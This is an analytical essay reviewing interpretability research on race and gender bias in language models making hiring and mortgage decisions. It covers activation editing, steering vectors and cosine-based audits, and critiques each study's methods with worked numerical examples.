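Few employers could retrain a large language model with a cosine penalty, but anyone who has a model's weights can edit its activations while it runs. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, used such an edit to reduce race and gender gaps in screening job applicants.

One experiment used 111 real résumés from people in information technology. Four versions of each résumé differed only in the name and pronouns, which suggested a Black man, a Black woman, a White man or a White woman. A language model then answered yes or no to whether each applicant should get an interview. The interview rate for each race or gender is based on about 222 answers, so changing one answer shifts the rate by almost half a percentage point.

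Every prompt also contained one of four anti-bias instructions. One reminded the model that discrimination is illegal, and another warned of legal consequences for favouring any group. A third told it to check for hidden assumptions, and the fourth explained the principles of equal opportunity at length. The gaps below are averages over the four instructions unless stated otherwise.

### Gaps that appear with realistic prompts

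Karvonen and Marks found race gaps of less than 2 points in four open-weight models when they used a simple prompt. They then told the models that the job was at Meta, named the locations and added a description of the company's culture from its careers page. Mistral Small 24B's gap in favour of Black applicants rose from 1.9 to 11.6 points. Gemma-3 12B's gap went from 0.7 points in favour of White applicants to 10.3 in favour of Black applicants. Three commercial models, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o, had gaps of 6.6 to 8.9 points with the Meta prompt. All the large gaps favoured Black applicants over White ones and women over men. The commercial models' gaps stayed about as large when Karvonen and Marks deleted everything about diversity from the Meta description.

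Asking commercial models to write a short justification before answering reduced the race gaps to between 0.2 and 3.8 points. This test used Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of Claude 4 Sonnet. Karvonen and Marks describe the bias as eliminated, which seems too strong given GPT-4o's 3.8-point gap. When the prompt also asked for only the top 10% of candidates, the gaps rose to between 4.6 and 7.7 points. The justifications never mentioned race or gender, so reading them would not have revealed the bias.

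No anti-bias instruction worked reliably. With the warning about legal consequences, Mistral's race gap was 4.1 points, compared with 13.0 to 14.9 with the other three instructions. But with the same warning, the gaps were 9.9 points for Gemma-3 12B and 10.8 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Every test included one of the instructions, so the results don't show how large the gaps would have been without them.

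Nguyen and Tan (2025) made that comparison in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, using two smaller models and invented applicants. They gave each applicant Asian, Black, Latino and White names, and scored bias as the standard deviation of the resulting decisions, averaged over applicants. The score ranges from 0 to 50. Telling Gemma 2B not to discriminate raised its score for hiring from 8.55 to 20.34, and stronger wording made it reject everyone. The same instruction reduced LLaMA 3.2 3B's score from 26.79 to 1.79, but also raised its acceptance rate by 30 percentage points, so it accepted nearly everyone.

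Gaps in favour of Black applicants are fairly new. An, Acquaye and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Discriminate in Hiring Decisions*, asked five older models to write acceptance or rejection emails and found small differences between groups, often to the disadvantage of Hispanic men. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, compared 14 models on 24,024 pairs of applicants each. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured White applicants by 2.12 points. Every later model had either no significant race gap or one in favour of Black applicants, of at most 3.01 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, had no significant gap for race or gender. However, the prompts included little about the job beyond the company, title and location, so this model could still have a gap if the prompts included the kind of detail that Karvonen and Marks added.

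### Setting a component to a neutral value

Karvonen and Marks looked for race and gender directions in a separate set of short scenarios, which a language model had generated for an earlier study of discrimination. At each layer of the model, the method works as follows:

1. Average the activations over all tokens for each group, giving r₊ and r₋.
2. Subtract one average from the other, divide each entry by its standard deviation, and scale the result to length 1. This gives the direction u.
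3. Find the midpoint between the two groups' components along u, b = ½(r₊ · u + r₋ · u).
4. While the model reads a résumé, replace every activation v with

v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

The edit replaces v's component along u with b. Karvonen and Marks applied it to every token at every layer, for race and for gender.

Suppose the groups' average activations are (6, 6) and (0, 2), and the entries have standard deviations of 2 and 1. The difference is (6, 4). Dividing by the standard deviations gives (3, 4), and scaling to length 1 gives u = (0.6, 0.8). The groups' average components along u are 8.4 and 1.6, so b = 5. An activation of (10, 5) has a component of 6 + 4 = 10, which is 5 more than b. The edit subtracts 5u = (3, 4) and leaves (7, 1), whose component is 4.2 + 0.8 = 5.

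Setting the component to zero would instead give (4, −3). Zero is further from the midpoint than either group's average, so the later layers would receive activations unlike those they normally process. In early trials, setting the components to zero worked for Gemma-2 27B and Mistral but left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. Karvonen and Marks suggest that Gemma-3's exceptionally large activations may be the reason. Nguyen and Tan found a similar difference when they edited a 500-dimensional race subspace in Gemma 2B. Replacing each applicant's component in that subspace with the average cut the hiring bias score from 8.55 to 5.31, whereas removing the component made the model reject every applicant.

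The neutral edit makes the component along the race direction, u, the same for every applicant, which is what matters. It does not make the activations orthogonal to u. For example, the edited activations (7, 1) and (3, 4) have the same component along u, but their cosines with u are 0.71 and 1. An auditor who required a cosine of zero would reject this edit and accept the one that stopped Gemma-3 from answering.

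The edit also does not remove all linear information about race. In the example, it moves the groups' averages to (3.96, 3.28) and (2.04, 4.72), which still differ because dividing by the standard deviations tilted u away from the mean difference. LEACE would make the averages equal. Because this edit does not, a linear probe might still recover race from the edited activations. Karvonen and Marks, who aimed to change the decisions rather than erase the concept, did not test this.

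### Gaps and costs after the edit

The table shows the race gaps in percentage points. Positive gaps are in favour of Black applicants and negative gaps are in favour of White applicants. The last column gives accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects.

| Model | Simple prompt | Meta prompt | Meta prompt with edit | MMLU, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 1.9 | 11.6 | −0.6 | 79.9% → 79.8% |
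| Gemma-3 12B | −0.7 | 10.3 | 0.2 | 73.2% → 69.5% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.5 | 3.8 | 0.5 | 77.3% → 76.2% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.5 | 2.1 | −0.5 | 75.7% → 75.2% |

Gender gaps were smaller to begin with. The largest, Mistral's, fell from 6.8 to 2.4 points. In another test, where the job was at General Motors and the prompt asked for only the top 10% of candidates, the edit reduced race gaps of 2.5 to 5.7 points to at most 0.6.

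These averages look better than the individual results because gaps in opposite directions cancel out. With the four anti-bias instructions, Mistral's race gaps after the edit were 3.2 and 1.8 points in favour of White applicants, and 0.9 and 1.8 points in favour of Black applicants. They average 0.6 points if opposite gaps cancel, but their average size is 1.9 points. The largest remaining gap with the Meta prompt was 5.4 points, in favour of women, for Gemma-3 12B. Some of this gap may be chance, since it is only 12 answers out of 222, but individual results matter because an employer would use one prompt rather than an average of four.

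The edit also changed overall interview rates. With the Meta prompt, Mistral's interview rate for Black applicants fell from 45.5% to 32.7%, while the rate for White applicants barely changed, from 33.9% to 33.2%. Gemma-3 12B's rates rose from 58.6% to 67.1% for Black applicants and from 48.3% to 66.9% for White applicants. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to the correction of bias. That cannot fully explain Gemma-3 12B's results, because it accepted both groups more often after the edit than it had accepted either group before. The edit must have affected something else that matters to the decision. Gemma-3 12B also lost the most accuracy on MMLU.

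### How much of the race signal the direction carries

The best evidence that the models' decisions use these directions comes from a test without racially distinctive names. Karvonen and Marks added a line to anonymous résumés saying that the applicant belonged to the alumni network of either a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly White one (Georgetown or Emory). Applicants from the historically Black colleges had an advantage of 2.3 to 7.6 points. The edit reduced the gap to about 1 point or less in three models, and changed Gemma-3 12B's from 7.6 points in favour of these applicants to 2.1 against them. A direction found in short scenarios with explicit signals of race therefore carried much of the signal that came from a college in a real résumé.

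Nguyen and Tan's race subspace generalised less well, and their edit could fail when the format of the prompt changed. They searched for a subspace in which swapping two applicants' components changed the decision in the same way as swapping the applicants' names. A subspace fitted to decisions in one task may depend on details of that task, which could explain the difference, but their models were also much smaller.

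An edit can also change decisions through a part of the network that the model does not normally use for race, as *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes. Suppose the first entry of an activation is 1 for one racial group and −1 for the other but has no effect on the decision, while the second entry affects the decision but is always 0. Activations then vary with race along the direction (0.71, 0.71), and moving an activation along that direction changes the second entry and therefore the decision. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) found such effects in unmodified language models when researchers had trained a subspace to change the output.

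This is probably not why Karvonen and Marks's edit worked. They computed their directions from differences between averages and did not train them to change decisions. In the example with two entries, the midpoint is 0, so their edit would change (1, 0) to (0.5, −0.5) and (−1, 0) to (−0.5, 0.5), creating a race gap where there was none. To remove an existing gap this way, the edit would have to create one of about the same size in the opposite direction, and do so for four models and several prompts.

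The models may still have race information elsewhere, even though the edit succeeded. Hu, Li and Gao (2026), in *Tracing the Latent Threads*, found that such information was spread over many neurons in three other language models. They trained race probes and looked for neurons whose output vectors had a high cosine with the probe weights. They had the models infer patients' race from clinical notes that mentioned only a language or country. Llama-3.1-8B labelled 395 of 537 White patients as Asian. Reversing the effect of neurons linked to explicit racial terms corrected about 80% of these errors. Neurons linked to indirect cues, such as countries, were more active on average, but reversing their effect corrected fewer errors. A high cosine helped to find neurons related to race but was not enough to tell how much they affected the answer.

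A cosine alone would not have predicted the hiring gaps either. The cosine between the race direction and the weights that turn the model's last activation into "yes" or "no" is the same for the simple prompt and the Meta prompt, because neither vector depends on the prompt. Yet Mistral's gap was 1.9 points with the simple prompt and 11.6 with the Meta prompt. The many layers between a name and the answer can use race in one context but not in another.

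Karvonen and Marks tried to predict the gaps from the models' internals. They estimated how much individual features in an early layer affected the choice between "yes" and "no". Models in which more of the influential features related to race or gender seemed to have larger gaps with realistic prompts. But Karvonen and Marks tested few models and could have done the analysis in many ways, and the approach did not reliably predict which anti-bias instructions would fail. A low cosine can still coincide with no effect. *Whose Effect Is It?* cites a model in which moral framing was easy to decode but nearly orthogonal to the direction that determined the model's judgments, and had no measurable effect on them.

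### Perceived expertise

Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, studied whether models represent some groups as more competent than others, even when their decisions are equal. They tested Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. To find an expertise vector e, they took the average activation for statements such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" and subtracted the average for statements by beginners. A person's expertise score is the component of an activation h along this vector:

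E = h · e / ‖e‖ = ‖h‖ cos(h, e)

As with a linear classifier's weights, two groups have equal average scores exactly when the difference between their average activations is orthogonal to e.

In the first experiment, the models answered 2,000 questions about 20 occupations, each followed by a remark such as "For reference, I'm a woman". Scores were generally higher when the user claimed a relevant occupation, and higher for adults than for children, so the vector seems to measure something like expertise. But scores also varied with characteristics that should not matter. Gemma-2-2B gave White and Black users higher scores than Hispanic and Asian users, while Gemma-2-9B gave high scores to Black, Hispanic and low-income users. The reading level of the answers changed with income but hardly changed with race or gender. The evidence on race and gender is uncertain because, according to the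 caption to the main results, there were no significant differences for either.

Fuentes and Mueller then used the 111 résumés from Karvonen and Marks's study. They steered the models up and down along e and compared hiring rates and expertise scores for Black women, Black men, White women and White men.

| Model | Hiring rate when steered down → not steered → steered up | Hiring rates of the four groups | Average expertise scores of the four groups |
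|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 24.8% → 49.6% → 74.6% | 46.8% to 50.5% | 34.91 to 35.07 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 52.7% → 78.4% → 78.4% | 76.6% to 80.2% | 67.01 to 67.28 |
| Llama-3-8B | 41.2% → 95.3% → 98.9% | 94.6% to 95.5% | 0.163 to 0.167 |

Steering changed the hiring rates of all three models, but the rates did not differ significantly between groups. Fuentes and Mueller conclude that the groups' internal scores differ even though their hiring rates do not. However, they report in an appendix that the score differences on this task were not significant either. Their evidence for hidden differences therefore comes mainly from the occupational questions.

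The steering results also don't show that a small difference in scores would affect who gets hired. In the experiments with questions, Fuentes and Mueller usually steered by adding or subtracting five times e, the average difference between experts and beginners. A change that large could alter decisions even if ordinary variation in the score does not. For Llama-3-8B, rejected applicants had slightly higher expertise scores than accepted ones. The vector may not be specific to expertise, because it had high cosines with vectors for several other desirable traits, such as leadership and collaboration. Steering Llama-3-8B towards collaboration raised its hiring rate to 100%.

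A second vector, built from résumés that did or did not suit the job, separated Llama-3-8B's accepted and rejected applicants much better. Subtracting it reduced the model's hiring rate to 2.7%. But Fuentes and Mueller had chosen the layer and position where this vector most increased the preference for "yes" over "no" on 20 of the test prompts, so they had partly selected it for this kind of effect.

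Whether unequal scores count as bias when decisions are equal depends on the definition of bias. Fuentes and Mueller define it as a mechanism by which irrelevant characteristics affect the model's assessment of a person's ability, so unequal scores alone count as bias. They argue that hidden differences could affect behaviour after further training or with an adversarial prompt. Karvonen and Marks's results support this concern, since adding a company description produced large gaps in models that had seemed fair.

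Hu and colleagues argue that the presence of racial information in a model is not a problem in itself, and that bias arises from how the model uses it. This view fits the ordinary meaning of discrimination in hiring better, because an applicant who gets the same decision under any name has not lost an interview because of their name. A difference in scores may come from the wording of the prompt rather than from an assessment of ability. For example, the word "woman" changes an activation in many ways, and some of that change may lie along e by coincidence.

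It seems best to treat a difference in expertise scores as a reason for further testing, not as proof of discrimination. Equal hiring rates in one test are weak evidence of fairness. Each group in Fuentes and Mueller's study had only 111 résumés, and the confidence intervals for Gemma-2-2B's hiring rates extend about 9 percentage points either way. Their prompts gave only the job and the résumé, without the company details that exposed gaps in Karvonen and Marks's study. Repeating the test with those details would show whether the groups with lower scores also get fewer interviews.

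## Mortgage decisions with a race signal that outputs do not show

In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) found that a model made equal mortgage lending decisions about groups that it represents differently. This is a clearer case of the pattern that Fuentes and Mueller looked for in hiring. Tripathy and Buckmann work at the Bank of England but write in their own names, and their paper is a preliminary draft. Their main model was the instruction-tuned Gemma-3-12B-IT, which Karvonen and Marks also tested on hiring.

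Tripathy and Buckmann invented 1,500 pairs of US mortgage applications. Each application listed a name, credit score, income, loan amount, loan-to-value ratio and county. The applications in each pair differed only in the name, which came from a list of 15 White-associated names or 15 Black-associated names. They prompted the model to act as a mortgage underwriter and answer "A" to approve or "B" to deny, and allowed no other answer.

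The model approved 27.27% of the applications with White-associated names and 27.13% of those with Black-associated names. Its decisions differed in only 22 pairs, with just the White-associated name approved in 12 and just the Black-associated name in 10. With so few disagreements, a true gap of more than about 0.7 percentage points against Black-associated names is unlikely. This is much stronger evidence of equal treatment than the 111 résumés in the hiring studies could provide. Approval rates also rose with credit scores, so the model was not deciding at random.

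Earlier mortgage studies did find racial gaps. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (Bowen, Stein and colleagues, 2024) tested eight models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI on real loan applications with a race and credit score added. On average, Black applicants needed a credit score about 52 points higher than White applicants for the same approval rate. Gaps also appeared when only the name suggested race, but telling the model to use no bias eliminated the gap in approvals. *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (Cook and Kazinnik, 2025) found gaps in several open-weight models. When credit scores were low, one quoted Black applicants higher interest rates but was more confident about approving their loans. As in hiring, equal rates in one test may therefore not hold for another question or a more detailed prompt.

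### A cosine near 1 and a growing difference

Tripathy and Buckmann took the model's representation at the last token of the prompt in each layer. The cosine between the two representations in each pair stayed near 1 in every layer, with a small dip in the last. They also calculated the mean-difference vector μ (Black-associated names minus White-associated names). Its length grew from about 0 in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-to-last, then dropped to about 8 in the last.

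This cosine compares the representations of two paired applicants with each other. It does not compare a representation or a classifier's weights with the sensitive vector, μ, so it gives no information about the direction of μ.

A short calculation shows why the cosine barely changed. At layers 24 and 46, μ was about 1% as long as a typical representation. Suppose one applicant's representation has a length of 100, and changing the name adds a vector of length 1 at a right angle to it. The new length is √(100² + 1²), and the dot product of the two representations is still 100², so

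cos = 100² / (100 × √(100² + 1²)) = 1/√1.0001 ≈ 0.99995

The angle between them is about 0.6 degrees. A difference of this size in any other direction would give nearly the same cosine or a higher one. If it pointed along the original representation, the cosine would be exactly 1. Individual pairs may differ by more than 1%, because some differences cancel out in the average, but even a 5% difference would give a cosine of 0.999.

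Comparing each applicant's representation with μ would not help much either, because all the representations share a large component that keeps their cosines with μ nearly equal. The auditor would first have to subtract the average representation.

A cosine near 1 is poor evidence that two prompts are similar. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) compared the representations of thousands of different trivia questions in Gemma 3 27B, a larger model from the same family. 95% of the cosines between representations at the same position in the prompt were at least 0.998.

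The growth of μ is also limited evidence for Tripathy and Buckmann's interpretation that the model amplifies the race signal, because representations in Gemma models grow as a whole. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) found that their average length rose from about 940 to 42,900 across the layers of another Gemma model. In the mortgage study, μ was about 1% of the length of a representation at both layer 24 and layer 46, so its relative size hardly changed. Relative size matters more than absolute size because Gemma models rescale the representation before each layer processes it.

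Tripathy and Buckmann describe the drop in the last layer as a final safeguard that suppresses the signal, but rescaling may also explain it. They got the representations from the Hugging Face software library, which usually applies the model's final normalisation to the last representation it returns. That step shrinks the whole vector, including the part that varies with race. A safeguard that made paired applicants more alike should also have raised the cosine between their representations, but the cosine fell slightly.

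### Steering as a test of use

To find out whether the difference affects decisions, Tripathy and Buckmann steered the model, replacing each representation h at a chosen layer with

h′ = h + αμ

A positive α moves the representation towards those for Black-associated names, and a negative α moves it towards those for White-associated names. The experiment used strengths of 5 to 40 in both directions on 100 pairs. Without steering, the model approved 32 of the applications with White-associated names and 31 of those with Black-associated names.

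| Names | Original decision | Steered towards | Decisions that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-associated | Approve | Black-associated | Almost all at strength 40, in layers 18 to 24 |
| Black-associated | Approve | White-associated | Few |
| White-associated | Deny | Black-associated | Few |
| Black-associated | Deny | White-associated | Few |

(The draft's text describes the last row twice and never clearly describes the second, but it apparently reports few changes in both.)

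Tripathy and Buckmann call this effect asymmetric. If μ simply lowers the model's preference for approval, subtracting it should rarely reverse an approval and adding it should rarely reverse a denial, which would explain two of the three rows with few changes. The third row is surprising because subtracting μ rarely turned a denial into an approval.

This asymmetry may depend on how far the applications were from the threshold. Call the model's score for "A" minus its score for "B" the margin. Suppose the approved applications have margins of about 2 and the denied ones have margins of about −6. If adding μ at some strength lowers the margin by 4 and subtracting it raises the margin by 4, steering will reverse every approval and no denial, even though it moves the margin equally in both directions. The draft measures the effect of steering by the share of decisions that changed, but changes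 in the margin would be a better test of asymmetry.

Steering in later layers had little effect, even though μ was longest there. This fits *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), which found no meaningful relation across 50 behaviours between the size of the average difference in activations and the success of steering. To test whether the difference in later layers was only noise, Tripathy and Buckmann took μ from layers 40 to 46 and added it at layer 24. The vector from layer 46 reversed all 32 approvals at a strength of only 10. They conclude that the later layers still carry information relevant to the decision, but that the model no longer uses it there.

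When the main tests were repeated on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, both models also had similar approval rates for the two sets of names and a mean difference that grew across the layers. In Qwen, steering worked best in later layers and on applications with Black-associated names, the reverse of the pattern in Gemma. In Llama, steering produced no reliable changes in decisions. At the layers where it had an effect, Llama's combined probability for "A" and "B" fell below 50%, so the model was no longer following the instruction to choose between them.

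### Adding forty times the natural difference

The most serious objection to these results is the strength of the steering. Changing a name changes the representation by μ on average, which is a strength of 1. At layer 24, a strength of 40 adds a vector about 40% as long as the representation. If that vector is perpendicular to the original representation, the cosine between the original and steered versions is 1/√1.16, or 0.93, and the angle is about 22 degrees. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* mostly used vectors 6% or 15% as long as the representation to steer Gemma 3 27B. At 15%, the cosines were already between 0.992 and 0.995, below the normal range.

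Like the hiring edits, such strong steering could change decisions through a part of the network that the model does not normally use. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) built a small network in which this happens even at a strength of 1. One of its units adds the first two entries of a representation, subtracts the last two, and outputs the result if it is positive. For every natural input, such as (1, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 0, 1, 0), the result is zero or negative, so the unit outputs 0. The mean difference between the two classes is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and adding it to (0, 0, 1, 0) gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The unit then outputs 0.5, which alone reverses the network's decision. A researcher who saw only the reversal might conclude that the network normally decides this way.

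Tripathy and Buckmann addressed part of this objection with a placebo test. They formed pairs of applications that had either two different White-associated names or two different Black-associated names, and calculated a mean-difference vector from each set. These vectors were much shorter than μ and reversed far fewer approvals. This suggests that Black-associated and White-associated names differ in a consistent direction, unlike two arbitrary names.

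The placebo does not show that direction matters more than length, because the draft does not report rescaling the vectors to the same length. If a placebo vector is one-fifth as long as μ, using it at a strength of 40 adds no more than using μ at a strength of 8. Placebo vectors may be short because they are averages of differences that cancel out. If the order of the two names is arbitrary, one pair might differ by (3, 4) and another by (−3, −4). Each difference has length 5, but their average is zero.

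Both the average length of the individual differences and how closely they agree in direction therefore matter. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) found that steering was more reliable when the individual differences had higher cosines with the steering vector. Tripathy and Buckmann could report the same cosines for the race pairs and the placebo pairs. They could also repeatedly split the 30 names at random into two sets of 15, calculate the mean difference for each split, and scale it to the length of μ. If μ reversed many more approvals than these vectors did, that would be good evidence that race matters, and not just any difference between groups of names.

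The cross-layer test has the same weakness. The vector from layer 46 is probably several times longer than the one from layer 24, since representations grow with depth. If it is four times as long, adding it at a strength of 10 is as large a change as adding the layer 24 vector at a strength of 40. The test shows that the layer 46 vector can change decisions, but not that it is more effective than the layer 24 vector relative to its length.

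The steering results offer the best reply to the objection that any large disturbance would make the model deny applications. Adding and subtracting μ at the same strength changes the representation by the same amount, so if the objection were right, subtracting μ from approved applications with Black-associated names should also have led to denials. Apparently it seldom did, so the direction of μ seems to matter, at least in Gemma. Random vectors of the same length would test this further. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) shows why such a control is useful. It steered the OLMo model towards or away from social events in stories, and a random direction also lowered the frequency of these events, by 6.6 and 7.8 points at the two highest strengths. The intended directions changed the frequency by 18 to 34 points relative to the random one.

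Even if direction matters, μ may be changing the answer through something other than race. "A" always meant approve and "B" always meant deny, so μ could simply shift the model's preference between the letters. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, tested for this problem with a task in which models chose a letter to label behaviour as taboo, normal or expected. They built steering vectors with one assignment of letters to labels, then changed the assignment and kept the same vectors. Under all five new assignments, the vectors steered models towards the old letter more than towards the intended label.

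This problem may be smaller in the mortgage study, because μ comes from pairs that nearly always received the same letter. But a slight preference for "B" could still matter when multiplied by 40. Before instruction tuning, Gemma-3-12B approved every application, which Tripathy and Buckmann attribute to a general preference for "A", so the letters can affect the answers. Swapping the letters and steering again with the same vector would be a simple way to check this.

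### What the name change itself shows

The original audit is the most direct test of whether the model uses the race signal. Changing the name changes the representation naturally, and it reversed only 22 of 1,500 decisions, in almost equal numbers each way. The steering test instead measures what would happen if the difference in representation were many times larger. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) makes the same distinction, noting that a steering vector can control a model's behaviour without representing a variable the model relies on.

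The two results may not conflict. Suppose the effect of μ is proportional to its strength, and the margins of the approved applications are spread evenly up to the point where a strength of 40 reverses them. A strength of 1 would then reverse about one approval in 40, or about 10 of the 409 with White-associated names. The audit found a net loss of 2 approvals, with a margin of error of about 9, which is consistent with either an effect of this size or no effect. The model could therefore have a small bias that is hard to detect in 1,500 pairs but that strong steering could make visible. The effect may also appear only at strengths that never occur naturally.

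Steering is better evidence that a model uses race when there is a gap in its outputs to remove. Cook and Kazinnik added a vector to counteract race in models that offered Black and White applicants different loan terms, which reduced the gap by about a third on average and by up to 70%. Tripathy and Buckmann found no clear gap to reduce.

Tripathy and Buckmann also used sparse autoencoders to look for individual features related to race at four layers, and found none. They suggest that the information may be spread over many features, or that the autoencoders were too small to isolate it. An auditor who looked only for a labelled "race" feature would have missed a difference that a simple subtraction reveals.

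They propose that regulators supplement output tests with steering tests. This is a reasonable way to find weaknesses, but a rule that no model may change its decisions under strong steering would be too strict. A model that treats every real applicant equally could fail because strong steering can create representations that no real application produces.

### A shared component that hides differences between groups

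Gemma's cosines are high because its representations all share a large component, the same problem that puts GPT-2's embeddings in a narrow cone. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (Robbani, 2026) examined how this shared component affects cosines between social groups in Mistral-7B. It compared the model's representations of 169 groups, each defined by two attributes, such as Asian Hindus or Democrats aged 18 to 29, with the groups' real answers to the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel surveys.

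For each pair of groups, Robbani measured how much their survey answers differed and calculated the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) between their representations. The rank correlation between these two measures shows how well the model's arrangement of the groups matches their real differences of opinion. A correlation of 1 would mean that both measures rank the pairs in the same order, from most to least similar.

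The average of the 169 representations was 95% as long as a typical one, so most of each representation was common to all groups. Suppose every representation consists of a shared part of length 3 and an individual part of length 1 at a right angle to it. If the individual parts of two groups have a cosine of c, the full representations have a cosine of

(3² + c) / (3² + 1) = 0.9 + 0.1c

Two groups with exactly opposite individual parts therefore have a cosine of 0.8, and two with unrelated individual parts have a cosine of 0.9. If the individual parts average to zero, the average representation has length 3, which is 95% of the typical length, √10. This simple model is close to Robbani's measurements, in which the median cosine between groups was about 0.90.

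Subtracting the average removes the shared part, but this did not consistently improve the match with the surveys:

| Groups compared | Correlation before subtracting the average | Correlation afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| All types together | 0.185 | 0.301 |
| Age and party | 0.455 | 0.375 |
| Education and income | 0.490 | 0.454 |
| Race and religion | 0.072 | 0.033 |

The correlation rose when Robbani combined all types of group but fell within each of the three types tested. Robbani attributes the rise to differences in scale between types, such as age-and-party groups and race-and-religion groups. Robbani did not use centring in the main analysis.

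Centring may have reduced the correlations within types because a centred cosine does not depend on how far each group is from the average. Centring can reveal a difference that a shared component hides, but it can also exaggerate a trivial one. Suppose the average representation is (3, 0). Two groups at (3, 0.1) and (3, −0.1) are only 0.2 apart and have a raw cosine of 0.998, but their centred cosine is −1, the lowest possible value. Two other groups at (3, 1) and (3, 2) are 1 apart and have a raw cosine of 0.965, but their centred cosine is 1, the same as if they were identical.

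The choice of which part of the model to read made a larger difference. Most studies use the *residual stream*, the running sum of all the components' outputs that passes from layer to layer. Robbani also read each of the 1,024 *attention heads*, components that gather information from other tokens in the prompt. With so many heads, the best one would show a high correlation by luck, so Robbani chose heads using three wordings of the prompt and tested them on a fourth.

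| Groups | Correlation, residual stream | Correlation, attention head | Effect on answers at layer 11 (p-value) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education and income | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.234 |
| Age and party | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.022 |
| Race and party | 0.28 | 0.47 | 0.114 |
| Religion and party | 0.17 | 0.44 | 0.150 |
| Race and ideology | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.002 |
| Race and religion | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.267 |

The heads matched the surveys better than the residual stream did for every type of group, though only slightly for education and income. The heads' smaller outputs (128 entries, compared with 4,096 in the residual stream) do not explain the advantage, because random 128-entry summaries of the residual stream did about as well as the full stream. Adding the heads' outputs together probably dilutes the information in each one.

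The wording of the prompt mattered too, especially for race. For race and religion, the same head had a correlation of 0.16 with one wording and 0.45 with another. Some of the correlation also came from similarity between the words used for the groups. For education and income, the correlation for the 16th head in layer 11 fell from 0.67 to 0.35 after Robbani accounted for this similarity.

### The best match and the effect on answers

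Robbani then tested whether the model used this information to answer survey questions. Replacing a person's whole identity in the prompt changed the predicted answers by less than 2% of the model's average error, so there was little effect to explain, even if the representations matched the surveys well.

To find out where the effect arose, Robbani replaced the outputs of all 32 heads in one layer, at the word giving the person's identity, with outputs for another group. A shift in the model's prediction towards that group's real answers would indicate that the model used the information. The last column of the table gives the results for layer 11, which Robbani chose for its good match. Only the effect for groups defined by race and ideology remained significant after a correction for multiple tests, although these groups had the second-lowest correlation with the surveys. Education and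 income had the highest correlation in the table but no clear effect on answers.

Replacing only the 16th head in layer 11 never moved the predictions significantly toward the other group's real answers, although this head matched the surveys for all six types of group. In all 12 pairs tested for race and religion, replacing it moved the predictions further from those answers than replacing a randomly chosen head did. Scrambling the replacement values disturbed the predictions about twice as much but did not move them consistently in either direction, so the movement away from those answers was not simply a result of disturbing the model.

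A component can arrange the groups in a way that gives a good match and still have no effect on the model's answer, because the effect depends on what later layers do with its output. For example, a head could place Democrats and Republicans far apart, but later layers could give that difference almost no weight when the model chooses an answer. A less accurate head could have more influence if later layers rely on it.

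Part of the discrepancy could come from the prompts, because Robbani measured the match with prompts that described only a person's identity and the effect with prompts that also asked a question. Adding a question reduced the 16th head's correlation for education and income from 0.67 to 0.10. But even when Robbani measured the match with questions included, the match did not predict the effect on answers at layer 11 (rank correlation 0.03).

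Alternatively, several layers may contain the same information, so replacing the heads in one layer would leave many copies that the model might still use. For age and party and for education and income, at least 84% of heads had a correlation above 0.3, compared with 5% for race and religion. Robbani replaced two layers at once for age and party, and the effect hardly changed, but did not try this for education and income. The evidence is also limited to six types of group with 12 pairs in each, and the tests of use covered only one model.

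Robbani tried to strengthen the effect at layer 11 of Mistral by moving the heads' outputs five times as far towards those for the other group. The predictions instead moved away from that group's real answers in all three types tested. Robbani suggests that the change took the representations outside their normal range. Tripathy and Buckmann's strongest interventions made a fortyfold change in Gemma. If a fivefold change can reverse an effect in Mistral, these interventions are a poor guide to the effect of the natural difference.
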